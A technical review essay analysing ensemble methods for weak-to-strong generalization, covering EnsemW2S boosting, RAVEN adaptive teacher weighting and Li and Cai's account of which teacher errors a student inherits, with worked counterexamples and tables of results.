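Agrawal and colleagues justify the bar differently. They treat 1 − ε_pre as the lowest accuracy the model can have, since fine-tuning should only help. This holds for the original, equal weights, but later rounds concentrate the weight on difficult tokens, where the pre-trained model might miss 90%. A new teacher that missed 65% of those tokens would clearly improve on the pre-trained model, but the algorithm would still reject it.

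### The votes in the published tables

The vote weights that Agrawal and colleagues report for the Pythia runs don't seem to come from their new formula. They lie between 8.7 and 11.7, whereas the new formula should usually give much smaller numbers. Even with a pre-trained error of 0.9, a vote of 10 would mean that the teacher missed only one training token in about 2,400. The older term, ln(c − 1), gives values around 10 for Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. These runs may have used that term, or the tables may report votes from an earlier version of the code.

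The inference is shaky, because the older formula doesn't fit the pattern across model sizes. On the random split of QuaRTz, the single 70-million-parameter teacher has a vote of 10.8 and the single 1-billion-parameter teacher has a vote of 9.85. Under the older formula, these votes correspond to training errors of about 0.50 and 0.73. But the larger model got 56% of the test tokens right and the smaller one 18%, so it seems unlikely that the larger model did so much worse on its training answers.

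Whatever the reason, the votes are so close together that the teachers would count almost equally. When the 70-million-parameter teacher was paired with a 160-million-parameter student, the printed vote was 10.81 for the single teacher and 10.67 at the third round. If the mixture used those numbers, weighting by accuracy had almost no effect, and any benefit came from training the teachers on different tokens. The published tables list no votes for the larger Qwen2.5 teachers that produced the headline results, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

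### Does the training error fall exponentially?

Agrawal and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the ensemble's training error falls exponentially with the number of rounds if every teacher's weighted error stays below ε_pre. Their paper contains two proofs.

The first proof has a basic error. It bounds the training error by a product of normalizers, the sums that step 8 uses for rescaling, and it needs each of them to be less than 1. But step 8 only raises weights before rescaling, so the sum is greater than 1 whenever a teacher earns a positive vote and misses any token. With a teacher error of 0.4 and a pre-trained error of 0.6, the sum is 1.5, and the supposed bound grows by half every round. The theorem as stated in the main text has a separate problem. It defines training error as the total vote weight of the teachers that miss a token, averaged over all tokens, so adding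 a teacher can never reduce it.

The second proof, in a later appendix, uses the ordinary error rate and a different product. Let r = ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre), which is 1.5 when the pre-trained error is 0.6.

1. Define a token's margin as the total vote for the right token, minus the total vote for all wrong tokens divided by r. A teacher that gets the token right adds α to the margin, and a teacher that gets it wrong subtracts α/r.
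2. Give each token a penalty of e^(−ε_pre × margin). Before the first round every margin is zero, so the average penalty is 1.
3. Each round multiplies the average penalty by Z = ((1 − ε)/(1 − ε_pre))^(1 − ε_pre) × (ε/ε_pre)^(ε_pre). This factor is 1 when ε equals ε_pre, and it falls below 1 as the teacher improves.
4. If the ensemble gets a token wrong, the token's margin is zero or negative, so its penalty is at least 1.
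5. The share of tokens that the ensemble gets wrong is therefore no larger than the average penalty, which is the product of the factors Z.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound. The appendix has a stray factor in its formula for the best α, but solving the equation correctly gives the vote weight the algorithm uses. When the pre-trained error is 0.5, Z reduces to 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is Freund and Schapire's bound for AdaBoost.

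Step 4 fails when the pre-trained error is above one half. Suppose it is 0.6, and the teachers cast votes totaling 1.0 for the right token and 1.2 for one wrong token. The ensemble chooses the wrong token, but the margin is 1.0 − 1.2/1.5, or +0.2, so the penalty is less than 1 and the proof undercounts the mistake. When ε_pre is at most one half, r is at most 1. Dividing the wrong votes by r then never shrinks them, so both the step and the theorem hold.

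The theorem itself is false above one half, as a small example shows. Suppose the right token is "more" at half of the answer positions and "less" at the other half. The pre-trained model gets 60% of these positions wrong, sometimes because it writes other words. Every fine-tuned teacher learns to write only these two words but can't tell from the question which is right, so it always writes the one with more total weight.

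Suppose the first teacher always writes "more". Its error is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so it gets a vote of 0.41. The "less" positions now hold 60% of the weight, so the second teacher always writes "less", with an error of 0.4 and a vote of 0.81. The "more" positions then hold 60%, so the third teacher always writes "more", and the teachers keep alternating. Every teacher passes the test in step 6 of the algorithm, so according to the theorem the training error should be below 47.3% after ten rounds and keep shrinking toward zero. But the ensemble writes the same word at every position, so it is wrong at half of them however many rounds are run.

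Most of the Pythia experiments probably fall in the range where the theorem fails. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the pre-trained errors, but on the random splits the single fine-tuned teachers got between 13% and 42% of the test tokens right on ARC and between 18% and 57% on QuaRTz. Training and test tokens are equally new to a model before fine-tuning, so its error should be similar on both. Unless fine-tuning made the models worse, the pre-trained error was above one half for every ARC teacher and very likely for the small QuaRTz teachers too.

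Even where the theorem holds, its bound is weak after five rounds. If the pre-trained error is 0.5 and each teacher has a weighted error of 0.4, the factor Z is 0.98, and the bound on the ensemble's error after five rounds is 0.90, well above the first teacher's own error of 0.4.

The theorem also covers a different procedure from the one that labels the student's data. It applies to training tokens with known answers, where each teacher votes for a single token and is always given the correct earlier tokens. The student's labels are instead sampled from mixed probabilities on new and often harder questions, and the teachers are given the tokens the ensemble has already generated. The two procedures favored different tokens in the "more" and "less" example above.

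Agrawal and colleagues add two bounds that extend the training result to new tokens. One treats the tokens as independent and includes a penalty for the complexity of the teachers. For networks of this size, that penalty is probably much larger than the other terms, as in the yes/no case. The other bound drops the independence assumption, which is a good idea, since the last piece of a long word is almost certain once the model has seen the rest. But it also drops the complexity penalty and adds only √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the training bound, where n is the number of training tokens and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, this is 1.4 percentage points. If this bound held, even an ensemble that had memorized every training token would get nearly every new token right.

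The argument mistakenly treats the ensemble as fixed before anyone draws the tokens. The teachers trained on those same tokens, and the complexity penalty is there to handle that situation. So the second bound gives no reason to expect good labels on new questions.

### Which conditions are enough

The example with "more" and "less" is an instance of a problem that boosting researchers had already worked out. In *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting*, Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) asked what a teacher must achieve so that some weighted vote of such teachers gets every training example right. Requiring more than 50% accuracy on every weighting of the examples is enough, but stricter than necessary. SAMME requires only that a teacher make fewer errors than random guessing, which is too weak. Even if teachers meet this condition in every round, no boosting algorithm can guarantee a lower training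 error from this condition alone.

EnsemW2S uses the same kind of condition as SAMME, with ε_pre as the threshold for weighted error. If ε_pre is at most one half, every teacher has more than 50% weighted accuracy, and boosting works. If ε_pre is higher, the condition allows teachers that all favor the same wrong token.

Mukherjee and Schapire solve the problem by penalizing some mistakes more than others. In each round, the boosting algorithm assigns a penalty to every possible answer to every example, and no wrong answer has a lower penalty than the right one. The new teacher's total penalty must be no higher than that of a hypothetical guesser that is always slightly more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. They prove that boosting can succeed if teachers meet this standard for every such set of penalties.

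There are many such guessers, since the wrong guesses can fall on different answers. Comparing teachers with one guesser chosen in advance gives a condition that is sufficient but too strict, because some sets of teachers that could form a perfect ensemble fail it. Mukherjee and Schapire also consider a more lenient rule, which compares the teacher with whichever guesser does worst under the current penalties for wrong answers. Teachers meet this rule if and only if some weighted vote of them gets every training example right. The rule is equivalent to the condition behind AdaBoost.MR, a variant of AdaBoost that compares the right answer with each wrong answer separately.

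The "more" and "less" teachers fail even the lenient rule. Suppose the penalty is 1 for writing "less" where "more" is right, or the reverse, and 0 for every other answer. A teacher that always writes the same one of these words is wrong at half the positions, so its average penalty is 0.5. Even the guesser with the highest penalty averages slightly less than that, because it chooses the right word slightly more often than the wrong one. EnsemW2S can't detect the problem because it penalizes every wrong token equally.

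With 10,000 answer tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, assigning a penalty to every possible token at every position takes 500 million penalties. *Online Multiclass Boosting* (2017) reports that the necessary and sufficient weak-learning condition requires too much computation to use in practice. Mukherjee and Schapire found that the best possible strategy under this condition usually takes exponential time, but they also derived an efficient adaptive algorithm that did well with very simple classifiers in their experiments. Most wrong tokens are never plausible at a given position, so a version for language models might need penalties for only a handful of them. This is speculation for now, since the EnsemW2S experiments don't test it.

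EnsemW2S may still work in practice. If the teachers' wrong answers scatter over many tokens, the right token can win the vote even when most teachers miss it. But small models share many of their errors, so they may often vote for the same wrong token.

### Testing the design choices

Agrawal and colleagues compared a mixture of probabilities with a mixture of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a single teacher can nearly rule out a token. If one teacher gives "more" 90% and "less" 10%, and an equally weighted teacher gives them 1% and 99%, averaging the probabilities leaves "more" at 45.5%, while averaging the logits cuts it to 23%. The probability mixture did better across the boosting rounds, so the researchers kept it. The size of the votes may have contributed to this result. If the algorithm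 added up logits with votes near 10 and didn't rescale them, it would exaggerate every small difference and almost always pick the top token.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried sliding windows that treat neighboring tokens together. They compared windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens on the 70-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter Pythia models, found no consistent difference, and chose the simplest, a window of one token. With the larger model, some of the ensembles were worse than the single teacher. In the main text, the window affects both the weights and the errors, but according to the figure captions it matters only when drawing tokens. The test is also weak evidence about longer answers, because they chose datasets with short outputs, and a window of 16 tokens probably covers many of these answers completely.

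Finally, they gave each whole answer a single weight, as AdaBoost does with examples, and report that separate token weights worked better. They say that errors are measured less accurately when each answer counts as one unit. This is reasonable, because a teacher that gets 80% of tokens right, independently, gets only 41% of four-token answers completely right. Counting whole answers therefore gives a decent teacher a high error rate and raises the weight of tokens it already gets right. But they give no figures for this comparison, and it seems to conflict with the window results. If a 16-token window often spans the whole answer and does as well as a single token, it isn't clear why weighting the whole answer should do worse.

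## Learning the teachers' weights while the student trains

Boosting calculates the vote weights before the student starts training, using the teachers' errors on their own training data. Those errors can be a poor guide to the teachers' accuracy on the student's examples when these come from a different distribution. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg), which trains the teachers separately, then keeps them fixed and adjusts their vote weights while the student trains.

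RAVEN is meant for distribution shift, where the data that the teachers label differs systematically from the data they learned from. To measure the effect of this shift, Jeon and colleagues took teachers trained on ordinary photos and used them to label photos with corruptions such as blur, noise or frost. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

Shift also makes the teachers differ more in accuracy. In the image experiments, teachers that differed only in their random seed had accuracies within two points of each other on familiar data. On photos from new wildlife cameras, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. An equal vote then gives the less accurate teachers as much influence as the more accurate ones.

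### How training sets the weights

Each teacher i has a weight θᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The student's label for an example is the weighted sum of the teachers' predictions, and the loss is

loss = cross-entropy between the student's prediction and (θ₁ × teacher 1's prediction + … + θ_M × teacher M's prediction)

Cross-entropy is low when the student gives high probability to the answers the label favors. Ordinary weak-to-strong training reduces this loss by changing only the student, but RAVEN also changes the teachers' weights.

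1. Train M teachers on labeled data, each with a different random seed, and set every weight to 1/M.
2. Collect the new, unlabeled examples on which all the teachers give the same answer.
3. Warm up the student on these easy examples only, keeping the weights at 1/M. This takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training run.
4. Switch to all the new examples. For each small batch, combine the teachers' predictions using the current weights, then take one gradient step on the student and one on the weights.
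5. Raise any weight that has fallen below 0.000001 to that value, and divide all the weights by their sum.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until training ends.

In the classification tests, the student's pre-trained network stays frozen, and training changes only a linear classifier, a single layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. Most of the experiments use three teachers, so learning the teachers' weights usually adds only three numbers to fit.

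The small steps in step 4 keep the weights from jumping to one teacher. With the student held fixed, the loss is a weighted average of the teachers' separate cross-entropies, so it is lowest when the single best-matching teacher has all the weight. The published pseudocode minimizes the loss fully each time, but the implementation takes one step per batch, so the weights move toward that teacher gradually. On text tasks, the implementation adds up the teachers' logits instead of their probabilities, so the loss is no longer a weighted average of their cross-entropies.

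### One update with two teachers

Suppose two teachers have weights of 0.5 each, and the student gives "yes" a probability of 80% on some question. Teacher A gives "yes" 90% and teacher B gives it 30%. Their cross-entropies with the student are

- A: −(0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.36
- B: −(0.3 ln 0.8 + 0.7 ln 0.2) = 1.19

A gradient step lowers each teacher's weight by the learning rate times that teacher's cross-entropy. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.464 and 0.381, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.549 and 0.451. The label for this question moves from 60% "yes" to 63%, closer to the student's prediction. The highest learning rate that Jeon and colleagues tried was 0.001, which would raise A's weight only to 0.5004, so a large shift takes many batches.

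This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if that answer is "no", the update has moved weight toward the teacher that is wrong.

The update also favors confident teachers. Suppose the student again gives "yes" 80%, and two other teachers give it 99% and 80%. Their cross-entropies are 0.24 and 0.50, so the more confident teacher gains weight even though the other one matches the student perfectly. This helps if the most confident teacher is also the most accurate, but neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data.

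### The shortcut and the warm-up

At the start of training, the student's classifier is close to random. If the teachers' weights could change immediately, they would shift toward whichever teacher happened to resemble the student. The labels would then look more like the student's initial guesses, and the loss would fall without the student learning much about the task. Jeon and colleagues call this a shortcut.

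The warm-up is meant to prevent this. The weights can't move during this phase, and the teachers all favor the same answer on the easy examples anyway. Jeon and colleagues cite a similar approach in image recognition. In *Webly Supervised Learning of Convolutional Networks*, Chen and Gupta (2015) trained a network on clean images from Google searches, then on noisier photos from Flickr. But agreement among teachers is weaker evidence that a label is correct than a clean image is, because teachers with similar training can all make the same mistake.

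### How this differs from boosting

RAVEN weights each teacher by its agreement with the student on unlabeled data, whereas Agrawal and colleagues weight each teacher by its errors on labeled tokens. RAVEN also doesn't reweight the teachers' training data.

The teachers' weights come from the examples that the student needs labels for, rather than from training examples that the teachers may have memorized. The disadvantage is that the procedure never checks the weights against correct answers.

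Two earlier methods, which Jeon and colleagues use as baselines, fall in between. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the teachers' weights in advance and trains the student to predict a distribution over their labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) uses specialist teachers and assigns each example to the one whose answer is closest to the current student's.

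### Images from new places

The main image tests use three datasets from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts in data. The tasks are to identify animals in photos from new wildlife cameras (iWildCam), tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and land use in satellite images from later years (FMoW).

The teachers are AlexNets, small image classifiers designed in 2012, and the student is a much larger vision model pre-trained without labels. The student's training and test images come from the same shifted data. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

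| Dataset | Average teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, three equal weights | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Jeon and colleagues report average accuracies of 49.70% for equal weights, 51.54% for RAVEN and 81.20% for the ceiling, a gain of 1.8 points for RAVEN over equal weights. But averaging their results on the individual datasets gives 51.97% for RAVEN and 84.14% for the ceiling, so the gain is probably closer to 2.3 points.

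The paper reports the same result as a 55% improvement, which is the relative increase in PGR from 10.39% to 16.09%. The student closed about a sixth of the gap to the ceiling instead of a tenth. The improvements of over 30% that Jeon and colleagues claim on shifted data are also relative gains in PGR.

RAVEN beat equal weights on all three datasets, but its gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points are about as large as the standard deviations across runs, which range from 1.6 to 3.9 points for the two methods. The runs also share teachers (run 1 uses teachers 1, 2 and 3, run 2 uses teachers 2, 3 and 4, and so on), so the ten runs give less evidence than ten independent runs would.

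RAVEN's advantage mostly disappears without a distribution shift. On ordinary ImageNet photos, its student scored 67.9%, compared with 67.1% with equal weights. A student trained with one teacher and Burns and colleagues' extra confidence term scored 68.3%.

### Which parts help

Jeon and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the same three image datasets.

| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR |
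|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 46.78% | 1.80% |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 49.76% | 10.39% |
| Equal weights, with warm-up | 50.51% | 10.67% |
| Learned weights, no warm-up | 51.37% | 14.28% |
| Learned weights, with warm-up (RAVEN) | 51.97% | 16.09% |

The largest average gain, 3.0 points, comes from replacing one teacher with three equally weighted ones. Learning the weights adds 1.6 points, and the warm-up adds another 0.6. On Camelyon17, however, equal weights with a warm-up did slightly better than the full method (74.1% against 73.7%), and on FMoW, learned weights did slightly better without the warm-up (29.8% against 29.5%).

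The evidence for the shortcut is mixed. Average accuracy fell from 51.97% to 50.86% when the weights could change during the warm-up, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But the student reached 51.37% with learned weights and no warm-up, where the risk should be just as high. On Camelyon17, letting the weights change during the warm-up gave the best result of any variant, 75.1%.

A more flexible version gave each teacher a separate weight for every example, so that a teacher could count more on the examples it handled well. Average accuracy was 50.11%, below the 51.97% for one weight per teacher. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting so many weights. Another possible reason is that separate weights make the shortcut easier, because each example's label can then move toward the student's own prediction.

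### Does the best teacher get the most weight?

By the end of training, the teacher that is most accurate on the new data usually has the highest weight, even though RAVEN never uses that accuracy. Jeon and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this. After the warm-up, the student roughly imitates the teachers' average. Jeon and colleagues assume that this average gives nearly the same answers as the best teacher, which is also the most confident one. The best teacher then matches the student most closely, so it gains weight.

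Learning the teachers' weights while the student trains can fail when teachers make the same errors. Suppose two teachers make identical errors and score 60%, and a third scores 80%. An equal vote follows the two weaker teachers whenever they disagree with the third, so the student learns to imitate them and the better teacher loses weight.

The failures fit this explanation. On iWildCam, the teachers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 7.1 points in runs where the best teacher ended up with the highest weight and 9.8 points in runs where it didn't. On Camelyon17, the standard deviations were 3.4 and 6.9 points. FMoW had no failures. RAVEN therefore tended to miss the best teacher when the teachers' accuracies varied more, which is also when choosing the right teacher matters more.

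In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues compare RAVEN with a student that learns only from the best of the three teachers, selected using the true labels.

| Dataset | Best teacher only | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 73.2% | 73.7% |
| FMoW | 28.6% | 29.5% |
| Average | 51.7% | 52.0% |

Matching a choice made with true labels is a good result for a method that uses none. But anyone who can label a few hundred of the new examples could simply make that choice directly. With 400 labels, a teacher's measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, which is small compared with the 6.6-point spread on iWildCam.

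Jeon and colleagues set aside 10% of the new data to choose learning rates and the length of the warm-up, but they don't say whether this data had true labels. If it did, they could have used it to identify the best teacher directly.

### Product reviews and medical questions

The text experiments test the same idea with language models, again using three teachers and a linear classifier on a frozen student. For Amazon product reviews, the shift is to new reviewers. For medical questions, the teachers train on Indian entrance exams and label questions from the US licensing exam (the MedQA dataset).

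| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Llama 1B → 8B | 68.17% | 68.60% | 68.45% | 71.14% | 72.15% |
| Reviews | Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 66.34% | 67.69% | 67.64% | 70.15% | 70.78% |
| Reviews | Qwen 0.5B → 14B | 66.34% | 70.97% | 70.52% | 71.34% | 75.66% |
| Medical | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron-7B | 25.70% | 26.00% | 25.70% | 26.50% | 27.60% |
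| Medical | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron-70B | 25.70% | 27.57% | 26.08% | 27.73% | 36.37% |

RAVEN's first two review results are the strongest in the paper. It gained 2.7 and 2.5 points over equal weights and closed most of the gap to the ceiling, with standard deviations between runs of only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. With the 14B student, it gained only 0.4 points over a single teacher. For familiar reviewers, it gained 0.1 points over equal weights with Llama and 0.4 points with Qwen.

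The large gains seem more likely to come from the warm-up, which starts the student on labels that all three teachers agree on, than from the learned weights. Favoring the best teacher can't explain them, because the teachers were almost equally accurate on new reviewers, with a reported standard deviation of 0.02 points for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen. The weights can't correct individual labels either, because each teacher's weight is the same for every example. Training a student with the same warm-up and equal teacher weights would test this, but the published ablations cover only images.

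The medical results provide very little evidence about the method. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, almost the same as the teachers' 25.70%. A five-option version also exists, and Jeon and colleagues don't say which one they used. With the 7B student, RAVEN beat the teacher by 0.8 points, about ten questions on the dataset's standard test set of 1,273. Because the ceiling is so close to the teacher's score, this small gain gives a PGR of 42.6%.

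The ceilings are also suspiciously low. In *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), the paper that introduced these medical models, the fully fine-tuned 7B model scored 47.9% on the five-option version and the 70B model scored 60.7%. Without fine-tuning, the 70B model scored 52.0% with five worked examples in its prompt. A linear classifier on the frozen model seems to use only a small part of the model's knowledge, so the ceiling in these tests is a poor estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

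### Choosing between two responses

Jeon and colleagues also used RAVEN to train a chatbot on preferences. The 0.5-billion-parameter teachers learned to predict which of two responses people found more helpful. They then predicted which of two new responses was less harmful, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on these predictions with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

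The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the language model GPT-4o judged the student's response the more harmless of two. The student's win rate was 62.73% with equal teacher weights and 64.04% with RAVEN, with a ceiling of 66.98%. The standard error on 1,000 test examples is about 1.5 points, so the 1.3-point gain could easily be chance. In a second test, where the teachers learned from summaries and the student learned to write in a more human-like way, the win rate rose from 68.09% to 70.37%.

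Standard DPO can't train the teachers' weights, because its loss depends only on which response the teachers chose. The modified loss also uses p, the ensemble's probability that the chosen response is better, which depends on the weights. Let a be the logarithm of the ratio between the student's current probability of the chosen response and its probability before training, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss is −ln σ(p × a − (1 − p) × b), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

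The student has come to favor the chosen response if a − b is positive, but raising p lowers the loss if a + b is positive. A teacher can therefore gain weight for reasons unrelated to whether the student agrees with it, so the explanation of why good teachers gain weight in classification doesn't apply here.

### More teachers, and more varied ones

Larger ensembles helped on two of the three image datasets. With seven teachers instead of three, RAVEN's score rose from 52.8% to 55.5% on iWildCam and from 29.5% to 31.9% on FMoW. On Camelyon17, it fell from 73.7% to 73.5% with five teachers. Jeon and colleagues found that the benefit levels off as the ensemble grows. The main comparison includes no equal-weight ensembles of these sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning the weights.

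Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that teachers that differ only in their random seed may not capture the diversity of human annotators, especially in fields that need specialist knowledge. They tried two ways of making the teachers more varied. When the teachers had three different network designs, average accuracy was 43.4% with equal weights and 46.0% with RAVEN. Most of that gain came from FMoW, where it was 5.7 points, compared with 1.9 on Camelyon17 and 0.3 on iWildCam. When the teachers were trained on data from different cameras, hospitals or time periods, average accuracy was 49.4% with equal weights and 51.2% with RAVEN.

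The other limit they acknowledge is that each teacher has a single weight, even though a specialist might be the best judge of one kind of example and the worst judge of another. Weights for each example could in principle capture this difference, but they did worse in the image tests, and Jeon and colleagues leave the problem of training them to future work.

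## Which teacher errors the student picks up

In two of the published experiments, the ensemble with less accurate labels produced the better student, even though boosting the teachers is meant to give the student more accurate labels.

Sang and colleagues compared two ways of bagging GPT-2-medium. One combined seven copies of the model, each trained on its own random resample of the data. The other used the outputs of 13 hidden layers (the 10th to the 22nd) as separate teachers.

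| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-2-medium | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven resampled copies | 71.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Thirteen hidden layers | 71.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

The layer ensemble was half a point more accurate as a teacher than the ensemble built by resampling, but its students scored 0.6 and 0.7 points lower. Sang and colleagues suggest this is because resampling keeps the members more diverse. But earlier in the paper they attribute the layer ensemble's high accuracy to the diversity of its layers, and they don't measure diversity in either case.

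In the other example, Agrawal and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to teach a 2.8-billion-parameter one on the random split of QuaRTz. The boosted ensemble's labels were 55.3% accurate, compared with 55.9% for the single teacher's, but the student scored 59.0% when trained on the boosted labels and 55.7% when trained on the single teacher's.

The other QuaRTz results show a similar pattern. Agrawal and colleagues tested 15 teacher-student pairs on each split. On the random split, boosting made the labels less accurate in eight pairs and left their average accuracy unchanged. All 15 students still improved, by 1.4 points on average. On the easy-hard split, label accuracy fell in 12 pairs and by 0.8 points on average, but 13 students improved and the average gain was 0.8 points.

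### Could it be noise?

Noise could easily explain the bagging result. The two ensembles differ by 10 answers out of 2,000 for the teachers and by 12 and 14 for the students, and Sang and colleagues give no error bars. If two students disagree on one question in ten, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points, or 14 answers, which is as large as the gaps.

The QuaRTz figures are averages over three runs. In the 410M-to-2.8B pair, label accuracy fell 0.6 points (standard error about 0.6), so the labels may have been equally good. The student gained 3.3 points (standard error about 1.2). Random variation alone is unlikely to explain why 28 of 30 students improved, even though many of the pairs share teachers.

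However, a biased choice of ensemble could explain the students' gains. If Agrawal and colleagues chose the number of teachers by comparing students on the validation set, they would have tended to pick rounds in which the student scored well by chance. Results with the smallest teachers give some reason to suspect this. In the nine random-split pairs with 70M or 160M teachers, the labels were 49% to 50% accurate on two-option questions, with or without boosting, which is no better than guessing. The students still gained 1.2 points on average.

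The boosted labels may also have been wrong in a less harmful way. If a teacher always picks the longer option and is right half the time, the student can learn this rule from the labels and apply it to new questions. The student can't learn a rule from an equally accurate teacher whose mistakes follow no pattern, so it may keep more of what it already knew. Combining several teachers might weaken a habit like choosing the longer option without making the labels any more accurate.

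### The part of an error that the student can learn

Li and Cai work this idea out exactly for students that learn linearly and minimize squared error, such as a single new layer on top of a frozen network. The answers of such a student can only be weighted sums of its features. When it trains on a teacher's labels, it learns the weighted sum closest to them.

For example, suppose there are three equally common kinds of question, represented to the student by x = −1, 0 and 1. The true answers are −1, 0 and 1 respectively, and the student can only fit a straight line.

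| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A's labels | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teacher A's student | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher B's labels | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Teacher B's student | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

Teacher A has three times the squared error of teacher B, yet its student makes no errors. Teacher A's errors (+1, −2, +1) dip in the middle, which a straight line can't follow, so they cancel out when the student fits its line. Teacher B exaggerates the slope, which a line can copy exactly, so its student learns the error.

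In general, let e be the teacher's error on every question. It splits into Pe, the part that the student can represent, and Qe, the part that it can't. P is a projection, which maps any set of answers to the closest one that the student can produce. Writing ‖·‖² for the average square over all questions, Li and Cai's formulas are

teacher's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's squared error = A + ‖Pe‖²

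where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student replaces ‖Qe‖² with A, so it beats its teacher exactly when ‖Qe‖² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5, made up of parts of 4 and 1, and A is 2. If the student can't represent the larger part, its error is 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6.

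The formulas also hold for an ensemble that averages its teachers' answers with weights that add up to 1, with e as the weighted average of their errors. The sizes of all the teachers' errors and the overlap between each pair aren't enough to determine the student's error. Li and Cai prove that the same sizes and overlaps are compatible with any student error from A up to A plus the ensemble's own squared error, provided that the spaces inside and outside the student's reach have enough dimensions.

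### Two teachers, two sets of weights

Suppose two teachers have uncorrelated errors. Teacher 1 has a squared error of 0.25 inside the student's space (the part the student can represent) and 9 outside it, for a total of 9.25. Teacher 2 has 1 inside and 0.25 outside, for a total of 1.25.

When the teachers' errors are uncorrelated, their weighted average is most accurate if each teacher's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error. The total squared errors give Teacher 1 a weight of (1/9.25)/(1/9.25 + 1/1.25), or 0.12. But the student's result depends only on the inside errors, which give Teacher 1 a weight of (1/0.25)/(1/0.25 + 1/1), or 0.8. The last column of the table gives the student's excess error, which is the amount by which its squared error exceeds A.

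| Weighting | Weight on Teacher 1 | Ensemble's squared error | Student's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the teachers' accuracy | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 2.63 | 0.31 |
| Best for the student | 0.80 | 5.97 | 0.20 |

Compared with weighting teachers by accuracy, the best weights for the student make the ensemble's own error more than five times larger but cut the student's excess error to about a quarter. An equal vote is also better for the student than accuracy weighting. Li and Cai prove that the harm from accuracy weighting has no upper limit. For any factor, they construct a pair of teachers for which accuracy weighting multiplies the student's smallest possible excess error by more than that factor.

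Choosing weights to maximize the student's gain over its ensemble doesn't work either. In this example, the gain is largest when Teacher 1 has all the weight, because that teacher's answers are so poor. The student's excess error is then 0.25, worse than the 0.20 it could have reached with other weights. A PGR measured against the ensemble has the same weakness.

### When another teacher helps

Two of Li and Cai's examples show how the usual reason to add a teacher, that it makes the ensemble more accurate, can mislead. Both start from a teacher with a squared error of 1 inside the student's space and 1 outside it.

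In one example, the new teacher has no error inside the space, and its error outside the space is twice the original teacher's and in the same direction. Its total squared error is 4, and giving it any weight makes the ensemble less accurate. But giving it all the weight reduces the student's excess error from 1 to 0.

In the other case, the new teacher makes the same inside error as the original teacher and the opposite outside error. Weighting the two teachers equally cancels the outside errors and halves the ensemble's squared error, from 2 to 1. The student's excess error stays at 1 for any weights, because the student can learn only the inside error, which both teachers share.

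Boosted copies of one small model could easily resemble the second example, because reweighting doesn't depend on whether the student would have learned the earlier teachers' mistakes. The same could have happened in the bagging experiment if combining hidden layers mostly canceled errors that the students would not have learned anyway. The accuracy figures can't confirm this. A better test would count how often each student repeats its own ensemble's mistakes on new questions.

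### What unlabeled data cannot settle

Unlabeled data can't reveal an error common to all the teachers, and that error can change the best weights. Li and Cai show this with an example.

Every question in the example has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. Teacher 1 always answers 2u + z + v, and Teacher 2 always answers −2u + z − v. The true answer is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

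| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2's squared error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student's squared error | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on Teacher 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

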